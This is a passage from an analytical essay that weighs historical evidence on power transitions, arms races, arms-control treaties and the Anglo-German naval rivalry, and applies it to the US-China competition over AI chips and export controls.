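Classicists also object that Allison misreads Thucydides. The historian Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power had not grown in the decade before the crisis that led to war, and that leaders on several sides made avoidable mistakes. This objection weakens the name "Thucydides Trap" more than Allison's count, because the Peloponnesian War isn't one of his sixteen cases.

Allison agrees that his list is too small to support laws, and says he did not mean to "create a data set for statisticians". In a 2015 article quoted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* (2016), he pointed to the four peaceful cases and wrote that leaders who let structural pressures drive them to war could not hide behind "a cloak of inevitability". The Belfer Center's director, in *Applied History*, calls the pattern a warning and says history offers no script. Hanania replies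 that Allison has also made a prediction, writing that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China "is more likely than not".

The warning itself seems sound to me, because many great wars did follow a shift in power. But the 75% figure has no such support and is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a war over chips. Avoiding this kind of war also would not rule out others. The Belfer Center counts 95 wars between states since 1816 and finds that only six meet its criteria for this kind.

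### Does catching up lead to war?

Allison's list has no comparison group. Great powers fought often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, whether or not one was catching up with another, so a list of rising powers alone cannot show that rising made war more likely. Researchers working on power-transition theory have tried to make the comparison. The theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that war between leading states is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing international order becomes as powerful as the dominant state.

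Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the national incomes of the strongest states over roughly twenty-year periods between 1860 and 1975, and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's income.

| Relation between the two states | Cases | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
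| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

If overtaking made no difference, all five war cases would involve an overtaking only about once in sixty tries. That calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but at least two of the five come from the same war, because Organski and Kugler studied four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars). Half of the overtakings also passed without war.

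Later researchers changed the list of states and the measure of power. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama (1988) included all the great powers, used a broader index than income, and still found that overtaking was associated with war. Woosang Kim (1991) added the strength of allies and found that equality and the challenger's dissatisfaction mattered, while overtaking added little. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) treated an unusually fast military build-up as a sign of dissatisfaction, and found war most likely when a challenger was both dissatisfied and equal in power. The evidence gives reasonable support to the view that rough equality between hostile states is dangerous, but weaker support to the more specific claim about overtaking.

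How close the chip dispute is to the dangerous period depends largely on how power is measured. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates and larger after adjusting for price differences. The dangerous period is therefore close or already here if power is measured by national income, but a long way off if it is measured by AI compute, where the American lead is much larger.

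Export controls also affect the two conditions in opposite ways. On this theory, they make war less likely by keeping China further from equality. But they also give China another reason to resent an order in which Washington decides who may buy what, and that makes war more likely. The tests above cannot show which effect is larger, because they did not cover policies that one state used to hold another back.

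### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) started a long argument with its finding on arms races and war. Wallace took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand. He multiplied the two growth rates and called a high product an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

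Critics found that Wallace had split wars among several countries into pairs, so the two world wars supplied many of his entries. They also found that, because he multiplied the two states' growth rates, one state arming very fast could produce an "arms race" with a rival that was barely arming. In a 1983 reanalysis, Paul Diehl merged disputes that belonged to the same war and counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years.

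| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Most of the effect disappeared. With only twelve arms races, chance could easily produce Diehl's remaining gap of 25% against 14%. Ten of his thirteen wars had no arms race before them.

Susan Sample re-examined the debate in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and concluded that arms build-ups and escalation were linked after all. In many of Diehl's apparent exceptions, the rivals did not fight over the dispute in question but went to war within five years. Most of the other exceptions came from the nuclear age. In later work, Sample found that build-ups were associated with escalation among major powers before the Second World War but not after it.

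All these studies began with disputes, so they missed any arms races that frightened rivals into avoiding disputes. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison therefore began with pairs of states that historians had identified as strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, and looked for arms races among them whether or not a dispute had broken out. Rivals in an arms race were more likely than other rivals to have disputes and to go to war. This is the best evidence against the idea that arming usually deters.

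A correlation between arms races and wars does not show that the races cause the wars, because governments that expect a war buy weapons. Imagine 100 disputes in which arms races have no effect on whether war breaks out. In 20 of them, both governments already expect war, and 70% of those disputes end in war. Only 5% of the other 80 do. Suppose that rivals race in 90% of the disputes where they expect war and in 10% of the others. Half of the disputes with an arms race would then end in war, compared with about 7% of those without one.

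| | Disputes | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 26 | 13 (50%) |
| Without an arms race | 74 | 5 (7%) |

In this constructed example, war is about seven times as common after an arms race, even though arms races have no effect on whether war breaks out. Researchers can control for factors they can observe, such as a border dispute or an alliance, but no dataset records how likely each government thought war was.

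If arms races cause wars, a treaty that stops the race makes both sides safer. But if states race because they expect war, the treaty does not resolve their quarrel and may fail as soon as one side decides that war is coming. Both explanations could be true at once, as in the security dilemma.

The arms-race studies apply less well to chips than the power-transition studies do, because they measured military budgets, and American and Chinese firms buy most AI chips to serve civilian customers. If compute counted as arms, annual growth in chip sales would be many times an 8% threshold. But Nvidia would sell as many chips as it could even if the two governments were on excellent terms, so growth in compute is poor evidence that either government expects a war. The share of each country's compute that its armed forces use might be a better sign, but neither government publishes it.

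### Forty-four attempts at arms control

None of these counts includes what governments did to restrain each other. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) has a table of 44 such attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. For each, the table records the kind of restriction, why states wanted it and whether it worked. The discussion of inspection above drew on their later article, which is adapted from the 2022 report.

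They rate the outcome of three ancient rules as unknown. Of the other 41 attempts, 29 had at least partial success that lasted, if we generously include those they call mixed. The results vary with what the attempts restricted.

| What the agreement restricted | Known outcomes | Lasting success, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | 16 | 10 |
| Making or owning the weapon at all | 7 | 6 |
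| Placing weapons in Antarctica, in space, on the moon or on the seabed | 4 | 4 |
| Spread to other countries | 4 | 4 |
| How many each side may have | 3 | 1 |
| Other, including tacit restraint | 7 | 4 |

A ceiling on AI chips would belong in the row with three entries: the naval treaties between the world wars, which Scharre and Lamberth call short-lived; the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which collapsed; and the series of American agreements with Moscow on nuclear weapons and launchers, which they call successful. New START, the last of these agreements, expired in February 2026. Three cases are far too few to give a success rate, but the high overall score comes from other kinds of agreements.

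Export controls look more like the four agreements to limit the spread of weapons, all of which had at least some success. But in those agreements a group of suppliers withheld dangerous goods from third countries, and they were not meant to keep a leading power behind its main rival. Scharre and Lamberth also rate two of the four, the controls on missile technology and on conventional arms, as only "some success".

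The totals overstate the success of arms control for other reasons too. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if states showed restraint, even where they had little wish to do otherwise. For example, the Outer Space Treaty banned military bases on the moon in 1967, when few governments were planning to build one. The table also leaves out most talks that produced no agreement. On their list, leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 18 years between 1868 and 1938, but the agreements in the table come from only seven of those years. The table's rows are uneven as well, with five nuclear treaties sharing one row and the Outer Space Treaty taking up two.

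### What went with success, and how chips compare

Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern by how much states want a limit and how practical it is. How much states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horror, where horror means cruel injuries, harm to civilians or a threat to political stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have given up chemical weapons far more readily because they are less useful. Both factors work against a limit on AI chips, which are valuable and not horrible. Fear of losing control of very advanced AI could take the place of horror if both governments came to share it.

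Whether a limit is practical depends on four conditions.

Complete bans have generally lasted better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on gas is easy to understand, but a ban on AI would start an argument about what counts as AI. A limit on chips would be clearer because inspectors can count them and test their performance. The American–Soviet treaties also show that complicated rules can work in peacetime between two parties.

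**The ability to comply.** At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers lost their way and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A chip agreement would face a similar risk, because a smuggler or a private data-centre operator could break it without the government's knowledge.

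Countries can sometimes check compliance with an arms agreement without inspectors. The naval treaty of 1922 had no provision for verification, perhaps because foreign observers could see large warships being built. Formal inspection has mostly been used for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, but only two major ones in all other arms control since 1945.

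Cold War treaties needed the consent of two superpowers. An agreement on AI chips would need more parties, but few for a technology with so many civilian buyers, because the supply chain has choke points.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference to whether states keep it. States broke binding treaties on gas and bombing but have kept informal understandings on neutron bombs. Fear of retaliation in kind matters more. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and restraint by one side alone was rare. A chip limit would need the same threat, so each government would have to be able to expand its compute quickly if the other cheated. The United States could probably do that, but China could not while it lacks EUV machines and enough memory, which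 makes a mutual limit less balanced than it looks on paper.

Agreements on new technology are also weak because negotiators guess wrong about where the technology is going. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned asphyxiating gas delivered by projectiles, but its wording allowed the German army to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A ceiling on chips could fail more gradually. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If other AI systems improved at that rate, developers would need only a sixteenth as many chips to do the same work after three years. The parties would have to lower the ceiling over time or accept that it only delays progress.

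However, a chip limit can tolerate some smuggling, whereas even one smuggled warhead is serious. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in one place, so a few hundred smuggled chips matter little. Lamberth and Scharre therefore regard large-scale training as the best point of control. Running a finished model takes much less compute, and once a developer has published the model or a thief has copied it, chip controls do little to keep others from using it.

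They recommend American control rather than a mutual limit. They would constrain China's production of advanced chips, keep American companies dominant at the choke points and leave Chinese firms dependent on American technology. That might slow China's military use of AI, and it may be easier to achieve than a treaty. But their survey found that restraint lasts when each side can answer the other's violations in kind, and keeping China dependent would take that ability away from China.

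## Britain and two rising powers: Germany and the United States before 1914

In the 1890s Britain had the world's largest navy and empire, but Germany and the United States were both growing faster. Britain went to war with Germany in 1914. It settled its main quarrels with the United States between 1896 and 1903, and the two never came close to war again. Allison counts the German case as a war and the American case as one of his four peaceful ones. Britain was the ruling power in both cases, in the same years, so they are easier to compare than cases drawn from across the five centuries his list covers. They still differ in distance from Britain, form of government and what the rising power wanted, among other things.

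### The naval race with Germany

Germany's Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, at a cost of 58 million marks a year for seven years, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. A second law in 1900 doubled the number. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, as the historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). That ratio would give Germany a chance of winning in the North Sea, and Tirpitz thought the threat would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

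Until about 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. That year the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship with ten heavy guns where older ships usually had four. Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that it wiped out Britain's existing lead by making earlier battleships obsolete. Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in 1911, thought the older ships still counted for a lot. He told Parliament that Britain's superiority would be greater if every dreadnought in the world sank overnight (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, 1912). German yards could soon build dreadnoughts too. A new generation of Nvidia chips, by contrast, preserves the American lead because no Chinese foundry can match the process used to make them.

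Germany planned three large warships a year under a law of 1906 and four under another of 1908. In March 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might be building faster than it admitted and could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The British cabinet, which had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, ordered eight. Germany turned out to have nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. The alarm arose partly because the arms maker Krupp had enlarged its works for guns and gun mountings, which took longer to make than hulls. Some of the warnings came from a British manufacturer who wanted orders. Foreign observers could count the hulls in a shipyard, but they could not count the mountings stored in a warehouse. Analysts have a similar problem today with Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory chips.

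Britain could afford this more easily than Germany could. The Liberal government raised new taxes in 1909, while the German government struggled to get political approval for new revenue. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26. Bönker thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, and that German naval leaders refused to admit it.

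### What each side asked for in 1912

In January 1912, a few months after a crisis over Morocco, Emperor Wilhelm II proposed direct talks. The British cabinet sent the war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin in February. Germany was about to pass another naval law, and Britain wanted it dropped or at least slowed. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany went to war with another country.

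Haldane's memoir, available on Project Gutenberg, gives the first German draft. The fullest source for the later drafts is a British Foreign Office statement of August 1915, printed in an American newspaper scanned by Utah Digital Newspapers. The Foreign Office was replying to a German account published that July. Each government was trying to blame the other for the war, but the German account, as summarised in a press report on Papers Past, gives much the same wording for the main proposals.

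| Proposal | What Britain would promise |
|---|---|
| Chancellor's first draft, February | "Benevolent neutrality" if Germany became entangled in a war |
| Revised draft | The same, provided Germany could not be called the aggressor |
| British offer, 14 March | No unprovoked attack on Germany and no aggressive policy towards it |
| German ambassador's addition | Neutrality if war was forced upon Germany |
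| Last British offer | Neither to make nor to join an unprovoked attack on Germany |

The similar wordings in the last two rows would have had very different effects in a European war. Suppose Austria and Russia went to war, Germany joined Austria, and German troops then attacked France. The British wording would let Britain help France, because defending France would not be an unprovoked attack on Germany. Under the German wording, Germany would say that Russia had forced the war on it, and Britain would have to stay out or break its word.

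Haldane had already told the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Britain could not allow Germany to take the French Channel ports, and that it had treaty obligations to Belgium, Portugal and Japan. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, also feared that a neutrality pledge would damage Britain's relations with other powers, according to Dominion's *Diplomacy of 1912* (1915). Britain could also keep its naval lead by building more ships, without pledging neutrality. Haldane warned the Germans that Britain would probably lay down two ships for each one they added.

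The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have wanted a deal, but Tirpitz could block one. The ambassador told Grey that the chancellor could recommend giving up the essential parts of the naval law only in return for a far-reaching guarantee, and admitted that this amounted to absolute neutrality. The law was also bigger than Haldane had realised. The emperor had handed him a draft, which he put in his pocket unread. Officials in London found that it included large increases in submarines, small craft and crews as well as the battleships they had expected.

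The two concessions also differed in how easily each government could take them back. Germany could pass a new naval law whenever it liked, as it did in 1906, 1908 and 1912. If Britain had abandoned France, it could not have counted on regaining French friendship when the next law passed. The same commitment problem would affect any deal in which Washington eased chip controls in return for Chinese assurances about Taiwan, because Washington could not recall the chips if Beijing withdrew its assurances.

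### Churchill's limit without a treaty

On 18 March 1912, while Grey was still exchanging drafts with the ambassador, Churchill took a simpler approach and told Parliament how many dreadnoughts Britain would start building over the next six years in response to each possible German programme.

| Ships Germany adds to its existing plan | German total | British total | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
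| 0 | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| 2 | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 27 | 12 |

Churchill warned that Germany would fall further behind with every ship it added, and promised that Britain would cut its own programme if Germany cut. The threat was public, and Britain could clearly afford to carry it out. Germany still added three battleships and two small cruisers under its law of June 1912, as Churchill later told Parliament (Hansard, 1914). In response, the British plan became 25 ships against Germany's 14, according to The Spectator (1913). Studies of arms control find that restraint depends on each side's ability to respond to violations, but in this case Britain's clear ability to respond did not produce German restraint.

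In the same speech Churchill proposed a "holiday" in which neither country would start building large ships in 1913. He expected this to cancel three German ships and five British ones and to save Germany between £6 million and £7 million. He repeated the proposal in 1913, but Germany did not accept it either time.

Historians disagree about whether Churchill was sincere in proposing a naval holiday. Bönker calls the talk of naval holidays propaganda, while the International Churchill Society (2015) describes a persistent attempt to stop the race. The ship counts give some support to the second view. Churchill had argued in the speech that fleets should be compared by subtraction, because in battle they would destroy each other ship for ship. By that measure, a holiday in 1913 would have cut Britain's planned lead from eleven ships to nine. In 1913 an opposition MP objected that giving up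 four British ships for two German ones would reduce Britain's margin (Hansard, 1913).

But Germany had reasons to refuse even a sincere offer. Part of the German press called it a trick, because Churchill had also said that British yards were too busy to take more orders. A naval holiday would have left German shipbuilders without work and kept Germany's navy second to Britain's. Nvidia and its suppliers would likewise object to losing business during a pause in making AI chips, though the country in second place might welcome a pause that applied to both countries.

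### Relations improved and war came anyway

After 1912 Germany shifted spending from the navy to the army. A 1913 law added well over 100,000 soldiers, and naval spending fell from more than half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913. Germany was now starting two or three large ships a year instead of four, and early in 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a British advantage of sixteen to ten. Churchill could truthfully say in February 1914 that Germany had not cut its programme, but few people in either government still expected Germany to catch up.

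The two governments also made progress on other disputes. In August 1913 their negotiators initialled an agreement on how to divide Portugal's African colonies if Portugal gave them up. The governments never signed it, because Grey insisted on publishing it and the Germans did not want to. In June 1914 the negotiators initialled another agreement, on the Baghdad Railway, a German-backed line through the Ottoman Empire towards the Persian Gulf. Britain dropped its opposition to the railway, and the Germans agreed not to build beyond Basra without British consent. Haldane had discussed both questions in Berlin in 1912. Britain and Germany worked together, too, to keep the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 from spreading.

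War began in the Balkans the following summer. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria attacked Serbia with German backing, Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany invaded France through Belgium. Britain then declared war on Germany. None of these steps was part of the naval race. Bönker agrees that the race did not cause the decision to go to war, but he thinks it contributed indirectly. It left the British and German publics hostile to each other, and defeat in the race added to German leaders' fear that their country was losing its place as a world power.

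### Could the war have been avoided?

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), the best-known structural account, traces the quarrel to Germany's faster economic growth and its position in the middle of Europe. Germany wanted to change the existing order and Britain wanted to keep it, so lasting friendship would have required one of them to give up something it thought essential. The 1912 talks fit this account well. The negotiators were polite and mostly sincere, but could not find a formula that let Germany defeat France without threatening Britain.

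In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark examined how the war began rather than why the powers were rivals. He described a small number of ministers, monarchs and officials in several capitals, none of whom controlled events or understood what the others would do. A review by E-International Relations quotes his description of them as "watchful but unseeing". Margaret MacMillan also stressed decisions in *The War That Ended Peace* (2013). Europe had survived several earlier crises, and in 1914 leaders who could have stopped chose to go on. The Carnegie Council talk *Was World War I Inevitable?* adds a practical objection to the word "inevitable", that people who believe a war is inevitable will not try to prevent it.

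Another structural argument gives Britain a secondary role. In an extract on Barnes & Noble's website, the historian Dominic Lieven describes the war as above all an eastern European conflict, which began with a confrontation between Austria and Russia. German generals feared that Russia's army and railways would soon be too strong to beat, and Haldane records open talk of "preventive" war in Germany as early as 1912. Germany's fear of Russia fits Powell's model better than the naval race does. Germany was rising relative to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia, and no British-German deal on battleships could have changed that.

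Historians have argued about 1914 for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. But Kennedy and Clark are partly answering different questions. Kennedy gives good reasons to think that Britain and Germany would have remained rivals, and Clark gives good reasons to think that this particular war could easily not have broken out when it did. Two governments can fail to settle a rivalry and still go decades without fighting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union later did. They can also settle several disputes, as Britain and Germany were doing by 1914, and then be drawn into a war that starts between their allies.

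### How Britain gave way to the United States

Britain's dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana was decades old when the United States intervened. In July 1895 the secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain submit the whole dispute to arbitration, and claimed that the United States was practically sovereign on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, refused. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a commission to draw the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Newspapers in both countries discussed war.

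In January 1896 the British cabinet overruled Salisbury and decided to negotiate. It accepted the American right to intervene and agreed to arbitration, but got an exception for land that either side had held for fifty years. The arbitrators gave Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed territory in 1899.

Britain gave up more over plans for a canal across Central America. Under a treaty of 1850, neither country could fortify it or control it alone. The United States now wanted to do both. In 1900 Britain accepted a revision that still banned fortification, but the US Senate would not approve it without changes that Britain rejected. The Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901 let the United States build and run the canal and dropped the ban. In return, Britain got a promise that ships of all nations would pay equal tolls.

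The last dispute was over the boundary between Alaska and Canada, which gold discoveries had made valuable. Theodore Roosevelt agreed to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge, but let it be known that he would send troops if it failed. In October 1903 the British judge, Lord Alverstone, sided with the Americans on most points, and the two Canadians refused to sign. Canada had lost territory to improve Britain's relations with the United States, and Taiwan's government might well see a warning in this.

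### Why the two cases turned out differently

Distance partly explains why Britain found its rivalry with Germany harder to settle than its rivalry with the United States. Churchill told Parliament that the German fleet was "concentrated within easy distance of our shores". An American fleet would have had to cross the Atlantic, so Britain could lose influence in Central America and still be safe at home. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because France was closer than Germany and had long been Britain's main naval rival, yet the two settled their colonial disputes in 1904.

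Many people at the time credited a common language and similar institutions for Britain's settlement with the United States. These surely made it easier to sell concessions to the British public, but they had not prevented the War of 1812 or the war scare of 1895. Perceptions of likeness also change with politics. The political scientist Ido Oren showed that leading American scholars, including Woodrow Wilson, admired Germany's constitution and administration before relations soured. Perceptions can also affect relations. The National Interest's *China and America* argues that British liberalism encouraged people to see Germany as an implacable enemy, and that this "perception spiral" helps explain why Britain did not accommodate it. If the argument is right, differences in government make it harder for Washington to settle with Beijing, though not impossible, as France's alliance with tsarist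 Russia shows.

Britain also needed its ships elsewhere. It was fighting in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 and could not match every navy in every ocean. Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, wrote privately in 1901 that the Americans could afford to build a larger navy than Britain's if they wanted one. By 1906 Britain had withdrawn its garrisons from Halifax and Esquimalt in Canada. Britain gave way over Venezuela in 1896, when it was worried about the French and Russian fleets. The first German Navy Law came two years later, which counts against the simple explanation that Britain made peace with America in order to face Germany. A general shortage of ships explains the timing better than a shared language does. The Americans also asked for things that Britain could give up without endangering itself, while Germany asked it to stand aside in a European war.

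In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Charles Kupchan explains reconciliation by both need and diplomacy. In his account, a state with too many enemies first makes a concession to one of them, the other side responds with restraint, and each comes to see the other's motives as less threatening. Trade and social contacts deepen only later, and then the two peoples start to describe each other as friends. Kupchan thinks that diplomacy drives the process and that trade mostly follows. He also argues that democracy isn't necessary, citing the cooperation between Britain and the autocratic powers of Europe after 1815. But he holds that lasting friendship requires some common culture and social orders that do not threaten each other.

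The United States gave back little, which weakens this account. It accepted the fifty-year rule in Venezuela and promised equal tolls, but these were modest concessions compared with Britain's over the canal. The better evidence of restraint is that American leaders did not then use their growing power to demand Canada, as a British pessimist in 1895 might have expected. A government can get this kind of evidence only by taking a risk. If Washington relaxed a chip control, it could learn something from whether Beijing stopped there or asked for more, but it would have to choose a concession whose consequences it could withstand if it had misjudged Beijing. A shipment of older chips might qualify, but EUV machines probably would not, because China could use them for years to build up its own industry.

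### The comparison with the technology contest

Brunnermeier, Doshi and James (2018), in *Beijing's Bismarckian Ghosts*, apply the German case to economic competition between the United States and China. In both cases, they see a rising autocracy that protects its industries competing with an established democracy that believes it has been cheated. Germany's economy was 67% of the size of Britain's in 1871 and overtook it by 1908. China's economy, adjusted for price differences between the countries, rose from 25% of the size of America's in 1990 to more than 100% in 2014.

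Radio is the most useful example here for AI chips. Guglielmo Marconi's company had the best long-range equipment and British support, and its operators refused to exchange messages with ships and stations that used other systems. The German government had its own engineers copy Marconi's designs, made two competing electrical firms combine their radio work in a new company, Telefunken, and helped it with military contracts. Telefunken sold to South America and Africa, where Marconi was weaker. Germany then organised an international conference that prohibited operators from refusing to exchange messages with rival systems, which left the British and German companies sharing the market.

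Britain and Germany reached an agreement on radio, a strategic technology, during the naval race. Radio was an easier subject than AI chips because a radio network becomes more useful to everyone when more ships can use it, and a ship in distress needs to reach whoever is nearest. Selling China more AI chips brings American buyers no comparable benefit. The agreement also did not protect Germany's communications in war. Britain had about 60% of the world's undersea cables, and when war began in 1914 it cut Germany's cables and intercepted the messages that Germans then had to send by other routes.

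Brunnermeier and colleagues wrote before the chip controls of 2022 but anticipated China's response, including a state fund to buy semiconductor technology abroad. They recommend that Washington compete through standards, research and alliances, and warn that heavy use of financial sanctions would speed up China's efforts to escape them. The same reasoning applies to chip controls. The German case gives less support to their criticism of tariffs. Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for British tariffs from 1903, but his party lost the election of 1906, and the broad tariffs that Brunnermeier and colleagues criticise date from 1932. The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026) is similarly imprecise about the timing when it describes Britain as resorting to protectionism before the First World War.

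The historian Odd Arne Westad makes the broader comparison with 1914 in *The Coming Storm* (2026). An extract, *How World War I Foretold Our Current Age of Competing Nationalisms* (Literary Hub), lists AI among the fields in which great powers now compete for supremacy. Westad worries that Washington and Beijing treat every dispute, from naval policy to technology, as proof of the same hostile intent, and that almost nobody tries to separate the disputes. His proposals include limiting arms races in sensitive technologies and avoiding embargoes that stifle trade. In a Stimson Center interview, *Arne Westad* (2026), he calls the book a warning, not a prophecy. A Lowy Institute reviewer similarly says the book draws historical parallels rather than making rigorous comparisons.

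Separating disputes is sensible advice, but Britain and Germany did much the same in 1913 and 1914, when they left the naval question alone and settled their disputes over Africa and the railway. Some of Westad's evidence is also weak. He says that opinion polls today show much more hostility than there was before the First World War, but there were no modern opinion polls then.

Peter Slezkine, interviewing Westad for the Stimson Center, asked why China could not be compared with the United States of 1900 instead of with Germany. Westad answered that the places where war might start today are in China's region, whereas those of 1914 were far from America. That is a good reason to fear that China will be drawn into a war. But Venezuela, Panama and Alaska were also close to the rising power and far from the ruling one, which made it easier for Britain to give way there. On geography alone,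 Taiwan is more like those places than like Belgium.

The United States depends on Taiwan's chip plants, whereas Britain needed nothing comparable from the Venezuelan border. In the naval race, Britain and Germany did not buy their heavy guns from a single factory in a country that Germany claimed as its own. An American concession over Taiwan could give China control of the plants that supply Nvidia, and a war could destroy them for both sides.

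According to The Globalist's summary, Westad thinks a compromise on Taiwan is possible in which the United States would rule out support for independence and China would promise not to use force unless Taiwan declared it. This has the same difficulty as the formulas of 1912, because in a crisis Beijing and Washington would probably disagree about what counted as a declaration.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect a different outcome from 1914, because they allow a losing country to destroy the winner's cities within hours. An American or Chinese leader would find it much harder than Germany's leaders did in 1914 to imagine a short campaign that ended in victory. Westad doubts that nuclear weapons still deter reliably in a world with more nuclear powers, and notes that people before 1914 also expected battleships and chemical weapons to prevent war, though neither gave a losing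 country that power. Nuclear weapons do less to prevent a blockade or a clash at sea that each side expects to keep small, and they would not slow the race for chips.

AI chip companies also depend on each other in a way that shipbuilders did not. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and British banks and insurers served German merchants. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe how British planners used information from those businesses to work out which raw materials Germany would run short of in a blockade. But Britain and Germany could each build a complete battleship at home, whereas neither the United States nor China can now make a leading AI chip without foreign machines, foundries or memory. This gives both governments a reason to avoid war that Britain and Germany lacked, but both are paying companies to develop the missing stages of production at home.

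## Treaties that limited weapons races, and treaties that failed

Germany twice ignored Churchill's offer of a pause in battleship building, but in February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, agreeing to stop building battleships for ten years. The treaty is probably the closest precedent for a ceiling on AI chips, because it limited how much each rival could own of an expensive industrial product in peacetime. People who argue about AI agreements more often cite the later nuclear treaties, which relied on satellites and inspectors.

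### The bargain of 1922

After 1918 the United States, Britain and Japan began racing to build warships. The historian John Maurer writes in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, that all three wanted to stop because of the expense. Japan's naval budget had risen from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921. The United States could best afford a race, but Congress did not want to pay for one and told President Warren Harding to call a conference.

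Harding would have liked to finish the ships. According to Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding planned to talk sweetly to the other powers first and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships each navy should scrap. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) gives the tonnage Hughes proposed and the tonnage the three navies finally gave up, which included ships they had planned or only half built.

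| | Hughes's proposal (tons given up) | Agreed (tons given up) | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 583,000 | 591,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 | 315,000 | 3 |

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships. France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons. The ceilings in the table come from Article IV of the treaty. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) rounds them to 500,000 and 300,000.

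Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength, and the Americans insisted on 60%. The gap was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed press reports that Japan would settle for 60%. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60% with little risk. He might have done so based on the press reports alone, but the cables removed the kind of uncertainty that Fearon blames for failed bargains.

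Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. An American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would have nowhere nearby to refuel or make repairs, so it would arrive weaker. That made Japan's smaller navy strong enough to dominate its own waters. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because he was sure Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines.

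The negotiation took less than three months. Hughes offered Japan a safer position at home in exchange for accepting second place, whereas Churchill's proposed naval holiday would have left Germany in second place with nothing in return.

### Cruisers, carriers and the London treaty

Although the treaty had no inspectors, the navies scrapped their ships as it required. But it set no total for smaller warships, which could each weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches. The navies began building cruisers of exactly that size. Over the next five years, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan together, according to Dingman.

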